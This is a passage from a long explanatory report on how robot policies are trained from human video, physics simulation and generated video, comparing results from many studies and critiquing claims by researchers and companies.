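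Recordings have to include hand-movement data to be this useful. In a comparison using 1,000 hours of video, a model that learned only to predict the video succeeded on 13.0% of tests with new backgrounds, compared with 34.8% when about half the footage came with hand-movement data. This is a reason to doubt that the number of hours of video on YouTube is a good guide to how well robots could learn from it.

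Here too, success rose faster when the extra hours added new tasks and scenes than when they covered the same ones.

### Adding human video to a robot model

Physical Intelligence started with a model already trained on a large amount of robot data, then added 14 hours of human video (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*). The videos showed people doing things missing from the robot data, such as tidying a kitchen the robot had never visited. In the final stage of training, half the data came from these videos and half from the most similar robot tasks.

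| What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The gains from human video depended on how varied the earlier robot training had been. Models pretrained on no robot data, or on a quarter of the available combinations of scenes and tasks, got no benefit. Clear gains appeared when pretraining covered three quarters of the combinations, and they were largest when it also included other types of robot.

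Kareer and colleagues also compared human video with new data from the robot they were testing. The two worked about equally well for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser. For clearing the table, however, the robot scored 65% with the robot data and only 25% with the human video. Recordings from a different type of robot helped with that task about as much as human video did, and also fell short of data from the robot being tested.

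### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-author of that paper, had already argued in his essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) against relying on simulation, hand-held grippers and human video as substitutes for robot data. He compares them to a spork, which is a poor replacement for both a spoon and a fork. He argues that as a model becomes more capable, it gets better at distinguishing the substitute from the real thing, so less of what it learns from the substitute carries over. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this withholds information it could use. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to robot data. He later said that many readers had been certain about the essay's argument, about half of them that it was right and the other half that it was wrong.

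Levine also argues, in The Peterman Post's interview *Sergey Levine* (2026), that robots need a foundation of real robot experience before they can make good use of other data. He thinks it would be wrong to start with internet video and add robot data afterwards. Similarly, a trainee pilot learns from a flight simulator because she already knows how the physical world works and can connect the simulation to it.

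The Physical Intelligence results fit this view of the order, but they are evidence against the claim that capable models will separate the two kinds of data. As the robot pretraining became more varied, the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings moved closer together, and more skill carried over. The experiment used only 14 hours of human video and added them last, so it didn't test the opposite order. Generalist and Nvidia started with human recordings, and their robots improved greatly.

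*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video with one pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data, after adapting both to the same 15 robot tasks. The two models predicted the robot's movements about equally well on those tasks, but on 25 other tasks the model pretrained on human video had about 20% lower error. Increasing the robot data from 100 to 5,000 hours had barely changed the robot-data model's error on those 25 tasks. Human video may have worked better partly because people work faster and pause less. A 100-hour sample of human data contained about 45,000 movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data.

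The same paper reports 90% success with unfamiliar objects on a real robot, but it compared human pretraining only with no such pretraining, so the result doesn't show that human data beats robot data. *Open-HumanWAM* later compared the two by success rates in simulation, and human pretraining did better with 500 to 5,000 hours of each. Ma and colleagues also added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data. Average success on 20 real tasks, with no task-specific training, rose from 20.0% to 30.5%, a real but modest gain for about four times as much data.

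These results make it hard to argue that robot data has to come first. The claim that a robot needs some data from its own body is better supported. GEN-1 used an hour of it per task, and EgoScale used four hours of matched robot data plus at least one demonstration of each new task. GEN-1.5 may be an exception, since a person's recording can be enough to prompt it, but Generalist doesn't say whether the model's pretraining included robot data or how success differed between human and robot prompts.

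The kind of substitute for robot data also matters. Generalist's devices record movements as well as images, so its data is closer to robot data than ordinary video is. One reader of Levine's essay pointed out that a human hand is more like a many-fingered robot hand than a gripper is. EgoScale somewhat supports this. When the team removed finger movements from the pretraining data and kept only the wrists, the robot did poorly on every task and often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon.

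### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that robots can't learn dexterity from video because it leaves out touch, on which human dexterity depends. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had developed good ways to record, store and transmit them. No comparable technology exists for touch.

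The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks singles out Figure and Tesla for betting on video of human hands, and he expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable.

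The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. Without feeling in her fingertips, the woman was slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. However, she had feeling in the rest of her hand and could sense the forces in her muscles.

EgoScale is the better test of Brooks's argument, because the human video had no record of touch and the robot relied on three cameras. The robot still learned to separate cards and unscrew bottle caps, and it improved steadily as the hours of video increased. Video therefore contains more useful information about dexterity than he acknowledges. But even with 20,000 hours of video, the average score was 0.71 with partial credit, far below human skill.

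GEN-1 is a less direct test because its training data was richer than the video that Brooks criticises. The data came from people wearing recording devices, which Generalist says capture faster and more fluid movements than teleoperation, partly because a teleoperator gets no force feedback. The wearers' movements therefore reflect what they felt, even if the devices did not record touch. GEN-1 does show that a robot can reach 99% on packing phones without a large stock of robot touch data.

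His objection may matter most when the robot's fingers hide the part it needs to see. The peg-insertion experiments suggested that extra demonstrations can't make up for a missing wrist camera, and they may not make up for missing touch either in jobs such as threading a nut behind a panel. Some developers have begun to include touch in pretraining, and Ma and colleagues cite one model, Being-H0.8, that learns from both touch and first-person video. Researchers could test the objection directly by training the same policy with and without touch on increasing amounts of data. If the version without touch levelled off at a higher failure rate, more hours of video would not close the gap.

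## Training in physics simulators

People have to record every hour of teleoperation and human video, but a computer can produce thousands of years of simulated practice in days. Policies trained in simulation are therefore limited mostly by how closely the simulated physics matches the real world, and rarely by the amount of practice. The match is close enough for walking, and real robots running policies trained entirely in simulation can now pick up and move rigid objects, although they often fail.

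### How a policy learns in a simulator

A simulator stores the position and speed of every object and robot joint, and repeatedly calculates where they will be a moment later. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, describes one step in roughly this form:

*x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*, *e*)

Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the command to the robot's motors, *e* stands for properties such as mass, and *x*′ is the next state. On a real robot, the same command from the same state leads to a slightly different *x*′, which causes the sim-to-real gap. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small errors can add up.

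Engineers can write a planning program that reads every object's exact position from the simulator and works out successful movements for the policy to imitate. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which thousands of copies of the robot practise at once and the training software makes the movements that earn high rewards more likely. OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand this way to solve a Rubik's Cube, as described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). The policy earned rewards for bringing the cube closer to a target position, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

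No single set of simulated properties will match the real ones exactly, so engineers vary them from copy to copy. A policy that can handle all the variations is more likely to handle the real properties. By the end of OpenAI's training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 mm, its weight from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real value is 9.8). Software widened each range when the policy did well at its edge and narrowed it when the policy did badly there.

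Engineers vary colours, lighting and camera positions for the same reason. OpenAI used a separate network to estimate the cube's orientation from camera images. When trained without randomized images, the network was off by 4° in simulation and by 129° on real images. With them, it was off by 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

Randomization can make a policy overcautious. Suppose two fingertips hold a 300-gram mug by friction alone. Each has to press with at least *mg*/(2μ), where *m* is the mug's mass, *g* is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. That is 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, but 4.9 if the mug is wet and μ is 0.3. A policy trained only at 0.5 may drop the wet mug. One that was trained at every value from 0.2 to 0.8, and can't detect how slippery a mug is, has to press with 7.4 newtons every time, which might crush something more fragile.

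A policy with a memory can avoid some of this by adjusting as it goes. In simulation, OpenAI's policy took about 1.6 seconds longer to flip the cube the first time than on later flips, which took around four seconds. After the policy had handled the cube for a few seconds, the researchers could tell from its memory, over 80% of the time, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

### Walking

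Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common way to train walking robots. Engineers first use reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy with information that only the simulator can supply, such as the exact friction and the shape of the terrain. They then train a student policy to copy the teacher using only the recent history of joint angles and motion readings, which a real robot also has. The student must infer that the ground is slippery from how the robot's legs have been moving.

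In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested in simulation whether training on many robot bodies prepares a policy to control a new one. They generated 1,012 virtual robots (348 humanoids, 332 four-legged and 332 six-legged) with different proportions, numbers of knees and ranges of joint movement, and set aside a fifth for testing. They trained a separate expert policy for each body, using 4,096 simulated copies of it in parallel, and then trained one policy to imitate all the experts.

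Within each class of robot, training on all the bodies instead of 5% of them could double the reward on unfamiliar bodies. The gains levelled off at about 100 bodies for four- and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids, which are harder to balance. Adding bodies helped more than adding data from a few bodies, much as adding new places helped more than repeating demonstrations in the experiments with real robot arms.

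The final policy, trained on 817 bodies, controlled two real robots without adjustment. The four-legged Unitree Go2 walked on cobblestones and grass, and it limped stably when the researchers reduced one knee's range of motion by 20%. The humanoid Unitree H1 walked in a laboratory, though it moved sideways slowly.

Training the experts took over 2 trillion simulation steps, which 160 graphics chips ran in about five days. If each step covers a fiftieth of a second, a typical rate for walking robots, that is about 1,270 years of practice. At the same pace, those chips would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 13 months. Practice with camera images would take longer, because the computer has to draw the scene at every step.

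The robot company Figure also trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and ran the policy unchanged on a real robot (Lee, 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*). Lee adds that the method works less well for many other tasks.

### Why handling objects is harder to simulate

A walking robot touches the world mainly through its feet, and engineers know its dimensions and weight because they built it. The ground is usually firm and still. If a foot lands a centimetre off target, the robot can correct the error with its next step. A robot's hand touches unfamiliar objects at a few small points, where a tiny error in position or force can make the object slip.

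Simulators usually describe friction with a few fixed numbers, although real friction changes with moisture, dust and wear. They also tend to treat objects as rigid, because that is much faster to compute, but fingertips flatten as they press and a shirt can crumple in many ways. In *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that contact forces vary so much that they are difficult to model accurately.

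Simulating even a toy takes considerable work. OpenAI's simulated Rubik's Cube had 26 blocks that could move in 66 ways in total. When the blocks were perfect cubes, the toy jammed too easily, so the team bevelled their edges by 1.425 mm. The team calibrated the physics only roughly and relied on randomization to cover the remaining differences from reality. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the labour of building a simulator that captures what determines success as one reason robots remain expensive to deploy.

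### The Rubik's Cube hand

The policy for OpenAI's robot hand accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. That is 114 million hours, more than 200 times the hours of human recordings used to train GEN-1, and all of it was with one object, a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them and flip the cube.

The hand solved a scramble that needed 26 quarter turns, the most that any cube requires, in two of ten attempts. It got through a 15-turn solution 60% of the time. With only ten attempts, the true success rate for the 26-turn scramble could be anywhere between about 3% and 56%. The full solution took 43 moves (26 turns and 17 flips), so a 20% success rate corresponds to about 96% per move (0.96^43 ≈ 0.2).

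In those attempts, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, it reached the halfway mark 20% of the time and never finished the full solution.

Broader randomization improved performance. A policy trained for about two weeks with randomization ranges that engineers chose by hand averaged 1.8 moves before failing. One trained for the same time with automatically widened ranges averaged 3.8. The best policy averaged 26.8, but it had both wider ranges and months of training, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

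### Policies trained only in simulation

More recent work has produced policies that handle many different objects. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes MolmoBot, a policy trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real robot data. Planning programs produced the demonstrations in more than 200,000 virtual indoor scenes, with varied lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. The programs sometimes failed and tried again, which gave the policy examples of recovering from mistakes.

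MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts to pick up and place objects, across four real settings at two institutions. The comparison model, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 39.2%, though it had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data and on a dataset from the same type of robot arm.

The paper attributes the difference to the data, but the model's design also mattered. When the researchers trained π0, an older Physical Intelligence design, on the simulated data, it did much better than the original π0, but its 46.5% success rate was only slightly above that of π0.5. A different design trained on the same simulated data succeeded 79.2% of the time. The simulated demonstrations also concentrated on a few tasks like those in the test, while Physical Intelligence's data covered many others.

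The team also varied the amount and variety of simulated data for picking up objects, testing each version in 30 real attempts. More demonstrations helped, but adding more kinds of object soon stopped helping on the real robot. Adding more virtual environments made little difference, possibly because even the smallest set contained many different rooms and so gave the policy all the visual variety it needed. That could explain the apparent conflict with the experiments in which demonstrations from new places helped most.

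Opening doors was harder. A version trained only on doors succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation, but a real robot opened pull doors in two of nine attempts and grasped the handle in four. Hardware faults account for some of the drop. The training data covers only rigid objects and objects with hinges or drawers, and the researchers say that reliable use may also require data from the place where the robot will work.

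The best evidence of reliability comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a policy, mainly on simulated demonstrations, to pick moving objects off a conveyor belt. They then used it to collect tableware in a working canteen, which had supplied none of the training data. Over seven days, the policy succeeded in 97.2% of more than 10,000 attempts, failing about 40 times a day.

The policy used depth cameras, which measure an object's shape. During training, the team added strong random noise to the colours and gradually removed it. This made the policy rely first on shape, which simulators reproduce well, and only later on colour, which they reproduce poorly. The approach suits dishes on a belt because the right grip depends almost entirely on their shape, but it would help less with an object like a wet sponge, where the grip depends more on other properties.

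### How many real demonstrations simulation replaced

Researchers often train one policy on simulated and real demonstrations together. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* and *HyperSim* (2026), a framework for moving simulated skills to real robots, both use the same formula:

loss = α × (error on simulated data) + (1 − α) × (error on real data)

The number α is the chance that a training example comes from the simulator. At α = 1 the policy learns from simulation alone.

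Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested training on a mix of simulated and real demonstrations in six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. Policies trained only on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task succeeded 45.3% of the time on average. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the average to 83.2%. The simulated scenes didn't have to match the real ones closely, but the share of simulated data in training mattered. For moving a cup, the best share was 99%, and raising it to 99.9% cut success from 95% to 60%.

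Simulation also filled gaps in the real data. In one test, the researchers left out all real demonstrations in which the cup stood in the middle of the table. Adding simulated demonstrations that covered the middle raised the humanoid's success rate there from 43% to 100%.

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Trained only on real demonstrations, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts with 10 demonstrations, 10 with 50, and all 20 with 150. Adding up to 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised its successes to 14 with 10 real demonstrations and 19 with 50.

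These results can be used to estimate how many real demonstrations the simulated ones replaced. For pushing, the estimates below interpolate between measured results. In the two-handed task, a humanoid passes a Rubik's Cube from one hand to the other by way of the table. It succeeded 15% of the time with 50 real demonstrations and 30% with 100, so estimating how many would match the 50% achieved with simulation requires extrapolation. The lower estimate assumes that success keeps rising at the same pace, and the higher one assumes that the failure rate falls as a power law in the number of demonstrations.

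| Task | Real demonstrations | Simulated ones added | Success | Real ones replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-handed cube transfer | 50 | 1,000 | 50% | 120 to 280 |
| Pushing | 10 | up to 2,000 | 70% | 70 to 80 |
| Pushing | 50 | up to 2,000 | 95% | 85 to 90 |
| Closing a cabinet door | 50 | 10,000 | 100% | more than 50 |

Replacing one real demonstration therefore took roughly 4 to 30 simulated ones in the two-handed and pushing tasks. The door result gives only a lower limit on how many real demonstrations the simulated data replaced, because the robot reached 80% with 100 real demonstrations and the maximum score with the simulated data. The estimates are rough, since the researchers tested most policies only 10 to 20 times. Paxton's optimistic calculation treated ten simulated years as worth ten real ones. At the rates in the table, those ten simulated years would be worth between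 four months and two and a half years.

The saving in human effort is smaller than it appears from the table. Maddukuri and colleagues' software made the simulated demonstrations by recombining pieces of demonstrations that people had recorded in the simulator. For the door, people recorded 100 demonstrations in the simulator, twice the number of real ones. Wei and colleagues used a planning program instead, so they needed no human demonstrations for their simulated data.

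Each additional simulated demonstration also helps less than the one before. When the arm moved objects from a counter to a sink, the first 500 simulated demonstrations raised success from 44% to 53%, and another 9,500 raised it to 67%. Wei and colleagues found that the gains eventually level off and that only more real data raises the maximum success rate. They confirmed this by using a second simulator in place of the real world, which let them run far more tests.

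One set of experiments suggests that accurate physics matters more than realistic images for pushing a block, because friction determines how the block turns. Maddukuri and colleagues found no benefit from matching the physics more closely when a humanoid only had to pick up a cup and put it down.

Wei and colleagues also found that the best policies learned to tell simulated images from real ones. Performance fell when the simulated images were perfectly realistic, because simulation and the real world needed different movements and the policy could no longer tell which one it was in. This counts against Levine's argument about substitutes for robot data, since being able to tell simulated data from real data helped here.

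### Goldberg's doubts and Vedder's forecast

Goldberg thinks simulation works for walking but is unreliable for manipulation, yet he co-authored the six-task study, which found large gains from simulated data. The two positions are compatible. Most of the study's tasks involved picking things up and putting them down, and its best policies still failed one time in six. The study leaves precise insertion to future work and describes cloth and liquids as hard to simulate. The MolmoBot and canteen results are stronger evidence against his view, because those policies relied wholly or mainly on simulation. But they involve rigid objects, so they don't count against his doubts about anything else.

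The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, a November 2026 essay, expects simulation to play a much larger part. His argument is based on the history of language models:

- Developers first trained language models to imitate enormous amounts of text, and the models often made confident mistakes.
- Reinforcement learning then made the models more reliable, because it rewards right answers and not just plausible ones. Most of the computing power for training now goes into it.
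- Robot policies trained by imitation are also unreliable, and people can't correct every robot on every new task.
- Robot developers will therefore pretrain by imitation and then use reinforcement learning in conventional physics simulators built from real scenes.

Vedder has a "high degree of confidence" in this approach. Some companies are already working on the simulators. World Labs bought the simulation company SceniX in July 2026, and World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning one physical task into many simulated ones for training and testing.

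The case for reinforcement learning is stronger than the case for doing it in a simulator. Walking robots show that the whole sequence, from simulated training to a real robot, can work. But a language model practises on problems whose answers are the same in training and in use, whereas a simulated grasp may succeed only because the simulator's friction model is wrong, and reinforcement learning will reinforce it anyway. Scanning a real kitchen captures its shapes and colours but not the weight of a closed carton or the slipperiness of a plate.

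The evidence from manipulation is inconclusive. OpenAI's hand learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, as Vedder recommends for the final stage, but it didn't learn by imitation first, engineers built its simulator by hand, and it succeeded on only about 96% of moves. MolmoBot and the canteen robot learned by imitation, so they support simulated data but not reinforcement learning in simulation. Reinforcement learning was only one of several changes behind GEN-1's gains, so its contribution is unclear. A good test would be to train a pretrained policy further in simulated copies of real homes and then count its failures in those homes, including with soft and wet objects.

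### What nobody thought to model

Randomization varies only the properties, objects and people that a simulator already contains. If the simulator does not model stickiness, varying the friction will not reproduce a jar with honey on the lid. If it contains no toddler, rearranging the table will not add one who reaches for the knife. The accelerated safety tests for driverless cars have the same limitation.

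Varying the simulation widely during training gives a policy some protection against conditions it hasn't seen. OpenAI's researchers put a rubber glove on the real robot hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the Rubik's Cube with a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained for any of this, but it still managed several turns and flips under each condition. The team didn't measure how much worse it performed.

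The tail model gives an idea of how much simulation could help. Suppose engineers can simulate 90% of the situations in which a robot would otherwise fail, and practice removes all of those failures. The failure rate falls tenfold, which would take 100 times as much real experience if *s* = 2. If they can simulate only half of them, the failure rate halves, which would take four times as much. Either way, the gain happens only once, and the remaining failures then fall as slowly as before, because the robot still has to meet those situations in the real world.

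Even this is probably optimistic, since the rarest events are the ones engineers are least likely to think of. The share they can simulate would then shrink as the robot becomes more reliable. Once a robot has encountered an event, developers can add it to the simulator and let the policy practise it thousands of times, so the policy could learn far more from one real failure than it does now. But somebody still has to notice the failure and work out which part of the physics caused it.

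## Training data generated by video and world models

Video generators learn from large amounts of footage, so, unlike physics simulators, they can produce a video of a robot watering flowers without anyone first modelling the flowers, the can or the water. Developers have begun to train robots on such videos, and in several experiments on real robots this helped, sometimes a great deal. But the gains vary widely between generators and tend to level off, and a generator can't show how a material behaves if its training data contained nothing similar.

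### DreamGen

A generated video shows what a robot would look like doing a task, but it contains no commands for the motors. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, describe a method from Nvidia that recovers the commands afterwards. It has four steps:

1. Engineers take a video model trained on internet footage and train it further on recordings of their own teleoperated robot. They adjust only a small set of added parameters, so that the model keeps most of what it learned from the internet.
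2. They give the model a photograph of a scene and an instruction, such as "water the flowers", and it generates a video of the robot carrying it out.
3. A second network, trained on the same robot recordings, looks at two frames of the video and infers the movements that would lead from one to the other. It then slides forward and repeats this until the whole video has movement labels.
4. The policy trains on the labelled videos, either alone or mixed equally with real demonstrations. The videos contain no joint readings, so engineers fill in zeros.

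Jang and colleagues first used the method to supplement small sets of real demonstrations, mostly 10 to 13 per task. Adding 40 to 300 generated demonstrations per task raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on four humanoid tasks, from 23% to 37% on three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on two tasks with a cheap SO-100 arm. The tasks included folding towels, hammering and scooping sweets, which are hard to simulate.

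The team also tried to teach the humanoid actions it had never performed. Their 2,884 recordings showed it only picking things up and putting them down. They generated 50 videos for each of 14 other actions and trained the policy on those alone. Average success rose from 11.2% without the generated data to 43.2% with it. The 11.2% included partial credit, for example for picking up a bottle but failing to pour it. With generated data, success ranged from 10% for closing a lunchbox to 95% for watering flowers. Across 13 tasks in rooms the robot had never been in, success rose from 0% to 28.5%, though the team had collected only photographs there.

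These results are good evidence that the video model supplied skills missing from the robot's own recordings. They don't show how generated demonstrations compare with real ones, because the comparison policy was trained without demonstrations of the new actions.

Generation also uses a lot of computing power. For one experiment in simulation, 1,500 graphics chips took 54 hours to produce 240,000 demonstrations, or about 20 minutes of one chip's time for each. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the generated data doubled, so each gain of the same size took twice as much computing as the last.

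Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 (2025) is a robot model whose pretraining included videos of 12 new actions generated by DreamGen. It succeeded on 38.3% of attempts at those actions, compared with 13.1% for its predecessor, GR00T N1. The improvement can't all be attributed to the generated videos, because Nvidia also changed the model's design, its vision-language component and its training objective. When Nvidia trained both designs from scratch on a simulated benchmark, the new one scored 93.2% and the old one 52.8%.

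### Adding generated data to the same real data

Researchers can measure what generated data contributes by training one policy on a set of real demonstrations and another on the same set plus generated ones. Three papers report this comparison on real robots. *BWM* (2026) compares a generator called the Boundless World Model with three others. *RoboDream* (Ye, Xue and colleagues, 2026) starts from real robot movements and generates new objects and rooms around them. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replays every generated demonstration in a physics simulator and keeps only the successful ones.

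| Experiment | Real demonstrations | Generated ones added | Success with real data only | Success with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BWM*, own generator | 50 per task | 40 per task | 50.7% | 71.0% |
| *BWM*, Ctrl-World generator | 50 per task | 40 per task | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| *BWM*, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 generator | 50 per task | 40 per task | 50.7% | 52.0% |
| *BWM*, WorldGym generator | 50 per task | 40 per task | 50.7% | 46.7% |
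| *RoboDream* | 50 | 100 | 36.3% | 62.5% |
| *Grounded-Dreamer*, Diffusion Policy | 5 per task | 50 per task | 8.6% | 52.9% |
| *Grounded-Dreamer*, π0.5 | 5 per task | 50 per task | 14.3% | 65.7% |

The *BWM* experiment is the most informative because only the generator changed. Each policy made 150 attempts, so two equally good policies could differ by about 11 percentage points by chance. By that standard, one generator clearly helped and the other three made no measurable difference overall, though data from WorldGym cut success on towel folding from 64% to 28%. The developers of the generator that helped ran the comparison and adapted the other three themselves, which may have favoured their own.

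How good a video looks is a poor guide to its value for training. The Boundless World Model scored 67.8 and Cosmos-Predict 2.5 scored 66.5 on a combined measure of image quality, motion and physical plausibility for fixed-camera videos, but the policies trained on their videos differed by 19 percentage points.

The movements in the *RoboDream* experiment came from DROID, a public dataset of robot recordings from many places, and the generator changed only the camera images. As a control, Ye, Xue and colleagues added the original DROID recordings instead of the generated versions, and success rose from 36.3% to 45.0%. About a third of the total gain therefore came from extra real movements, and the rest from showing them with the right objects in the right room. The generator can also save operators time. In one test, an operator steered the robot through the motions with nothing in its gripper,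 and the generator added the objects to the images afterwards. Recording 50 demonstrations this way took 55 minutes instead of two hours, and policies trained on them succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 36.3% for ordinary demonstrations.

In *Grounded-Dreamer*, 5 real and 50 generated demonstrations worked about as well as 50 real ones, which gave success rates of 53.6% with Diffusion Policy and 63.6% with π0.5. A generated demonstration was therefore nearly as useful as a real one, whereas in the studies of physics simulators it took roughly 4 to 30 simulated demonstrations to replace one real demonstration. When half of the generated demonstrations used for training were ones that had failed the check in the simulator, average success fell by about half for both policies. In one failed case, the generated video showed the robot completing the task although its gripper was in the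 wrong place.

This exchange rate probably holds only for small amounts of data. Success rates levelled off at about 150 generated demonstrations per task in *Grounded-Dreamer* and about 200 in *RoboDream*. Ye, Xue and colleagues suggest that limited variety in the retrieved movements or remaining flaws in the videos cause the plateau.

Two other studies give mixed results. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a policy on real and generated data together raised average success by 11% compared with real data alone. Generated data alone came within 4% of real data, although the generator had trained on 50 real attempts at each task. In *DexTouch-WM*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced half of 200 real demonstrations with generated ones. Average scores fell in five of six comparisons, in one case from 0.625 to 0.494, and stayed about the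 same in the sixth, so the generated demonstrations were worth less than the real ones they replaced. They may still have helped, because Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy on the remaining 100 real demonstrations alone.

### Can a generator teach what it never saw?

Sceptics argue that a generator can't teach a robot any physics that was missing from its own training data. Information theory supports a version of this argument. Let *W* stand for the facts about the physical world that a robot needs, *D* for everything the generator trained on, and *G* for the data it produces. *G* depends on *W* only through *D*, so

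*I*(*W*; *G*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. A million generated videos can't reveal more about the world than the generator's training data did.

Generated data can still help a robot despite the inequality. *D* includes internet video that the robot's policy has never trained on, which explains how DreamGen could teach a humanoid to water flowers. Engineers also add information when they photograph a new room, supply recorded movements or reject videos that fail in a simulator. Even without new information, training on one grasp under fifty kinds of lighting can teach a policy to ignore lighting.

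Supporters of generated data rely on recombination. Ye, Xue and colleagues treat movements, objects and scenes as separate parts that a generator can rearrange, as long as the same grasp works on the new object. They also expect internet video to contain many events that no robot has encountered.

Suppose a robot has learned to lift a white china mug by its handle, and the generator's training videos include 50 mug designs and 20 kitchens, which it can combine into 1,000 scenes. A generated video of the robot lifting a blue enamel mug in a dark kitchen is probably right, because the same movement would lift that mug. But suppose the robot has to lift a soft silicone cup, and the training videos include nothing like it. The generated video will probably show a firm pinch and a clean lift, as with any other cup, when in reality that pinch would squash the sides and spill the drink. Generating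 the scene in all 20 kitchens would give 20 videos with the same mistake, and training on them would make the policy more likely to spill, whereas one real attempt would expose the problem.

Jain and colleagues saw a case like this when their robot poured a cup of coffee beans into a bowl. Their generator had first trained on DROID, which probably contains few examples of loose grains, and it didn't predict that beans would scatter across the table. It predicted the scattering after training on real attempts at the team's tasks. A policy trained on 5,000 generated segments then did better on the pouring task than one trained on the real data alone.

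A generator also has to train on failures to show them accurately. *BWM* used generators to predict how often a policy would succeed on six tasks. The policy succeeded 50.7% of the time on the real robot, but the three rival generators predicted between 78% and 93%. *BWM*'s own generator predicted 87.3% when it had trained only on successes, and 58.7% after its training data included failures.

According to the survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), Kang and colleagues found that video models reproduced familiar situations perfectly but failed on unfamiliar ones, and even on new combinations of familiar elements. *ProPhy* (2025) says that larger models and datasets alone do not teach generators physical laws. Newer generators may do better, but their videos, like filmed ones, lack force data, as *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes.

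Other measurements can supply some of this information. Qin and colleagues trained a world model on 5 hours of robot data to predict touch as well as images. When they added 100 hours of data from people wearing pressure-sensing gloves, the model's score for predicting where the robot's hand would make contact rose from 0.55 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

### Generated driving scenes

Generated data suits driving better than manipulation, because a car mostly needs to recognise hazards and avoid touching them. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a generator built on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind (Waymo, 2026). Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.

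Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur and a truck facing the wrong way across the road. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. The generator can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a company's own driving are limited to that experience, while Genie 3 can produce situations its fleet has never encountered.

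Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported that Waymo would use these scenes to train its cars on rare situations. Waymo's announcement doesn't include any measurement of whether the scenes improve the driving, such as a comparison of driving systems trained with and without them, or a crash rate for either. It also doesn't report how closely the generated elephants and tornadoes behave like real ones, which matters if the car has to predict where an elephant will go next.

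Generated scenes alone are also not enough to estimate a crash rate, because engineers choose how often events such as tornadoes appear in them. The real frequency has to come from another source, as it did in the accelerated safety tests. The scenes can still reveal that a car mishandles flooded streets, and engineers could fix that without knowing how common floods are.

### Company claims about video pretraining

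Robot companies also disagree about whether to build their models on video generators. Generalist (2026) calls the current discussion of world models "idea-driven", meaning that researchers follow a fashionable method instead of choosing a goal and using whatever reaches it. It describes pretraining on language or video as a "crutch" for developers who lack robot data, and claims that training from scratch always works better with enough data and computing power. The company says it trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch. GEN-1's results show that this approach can work, but Generalist hasn't published a comparison with the same model pretrained on internet video. It says it has been combining ideas from world models with others for over a year, so its objection is mainly to treating them as a goal in themselves.

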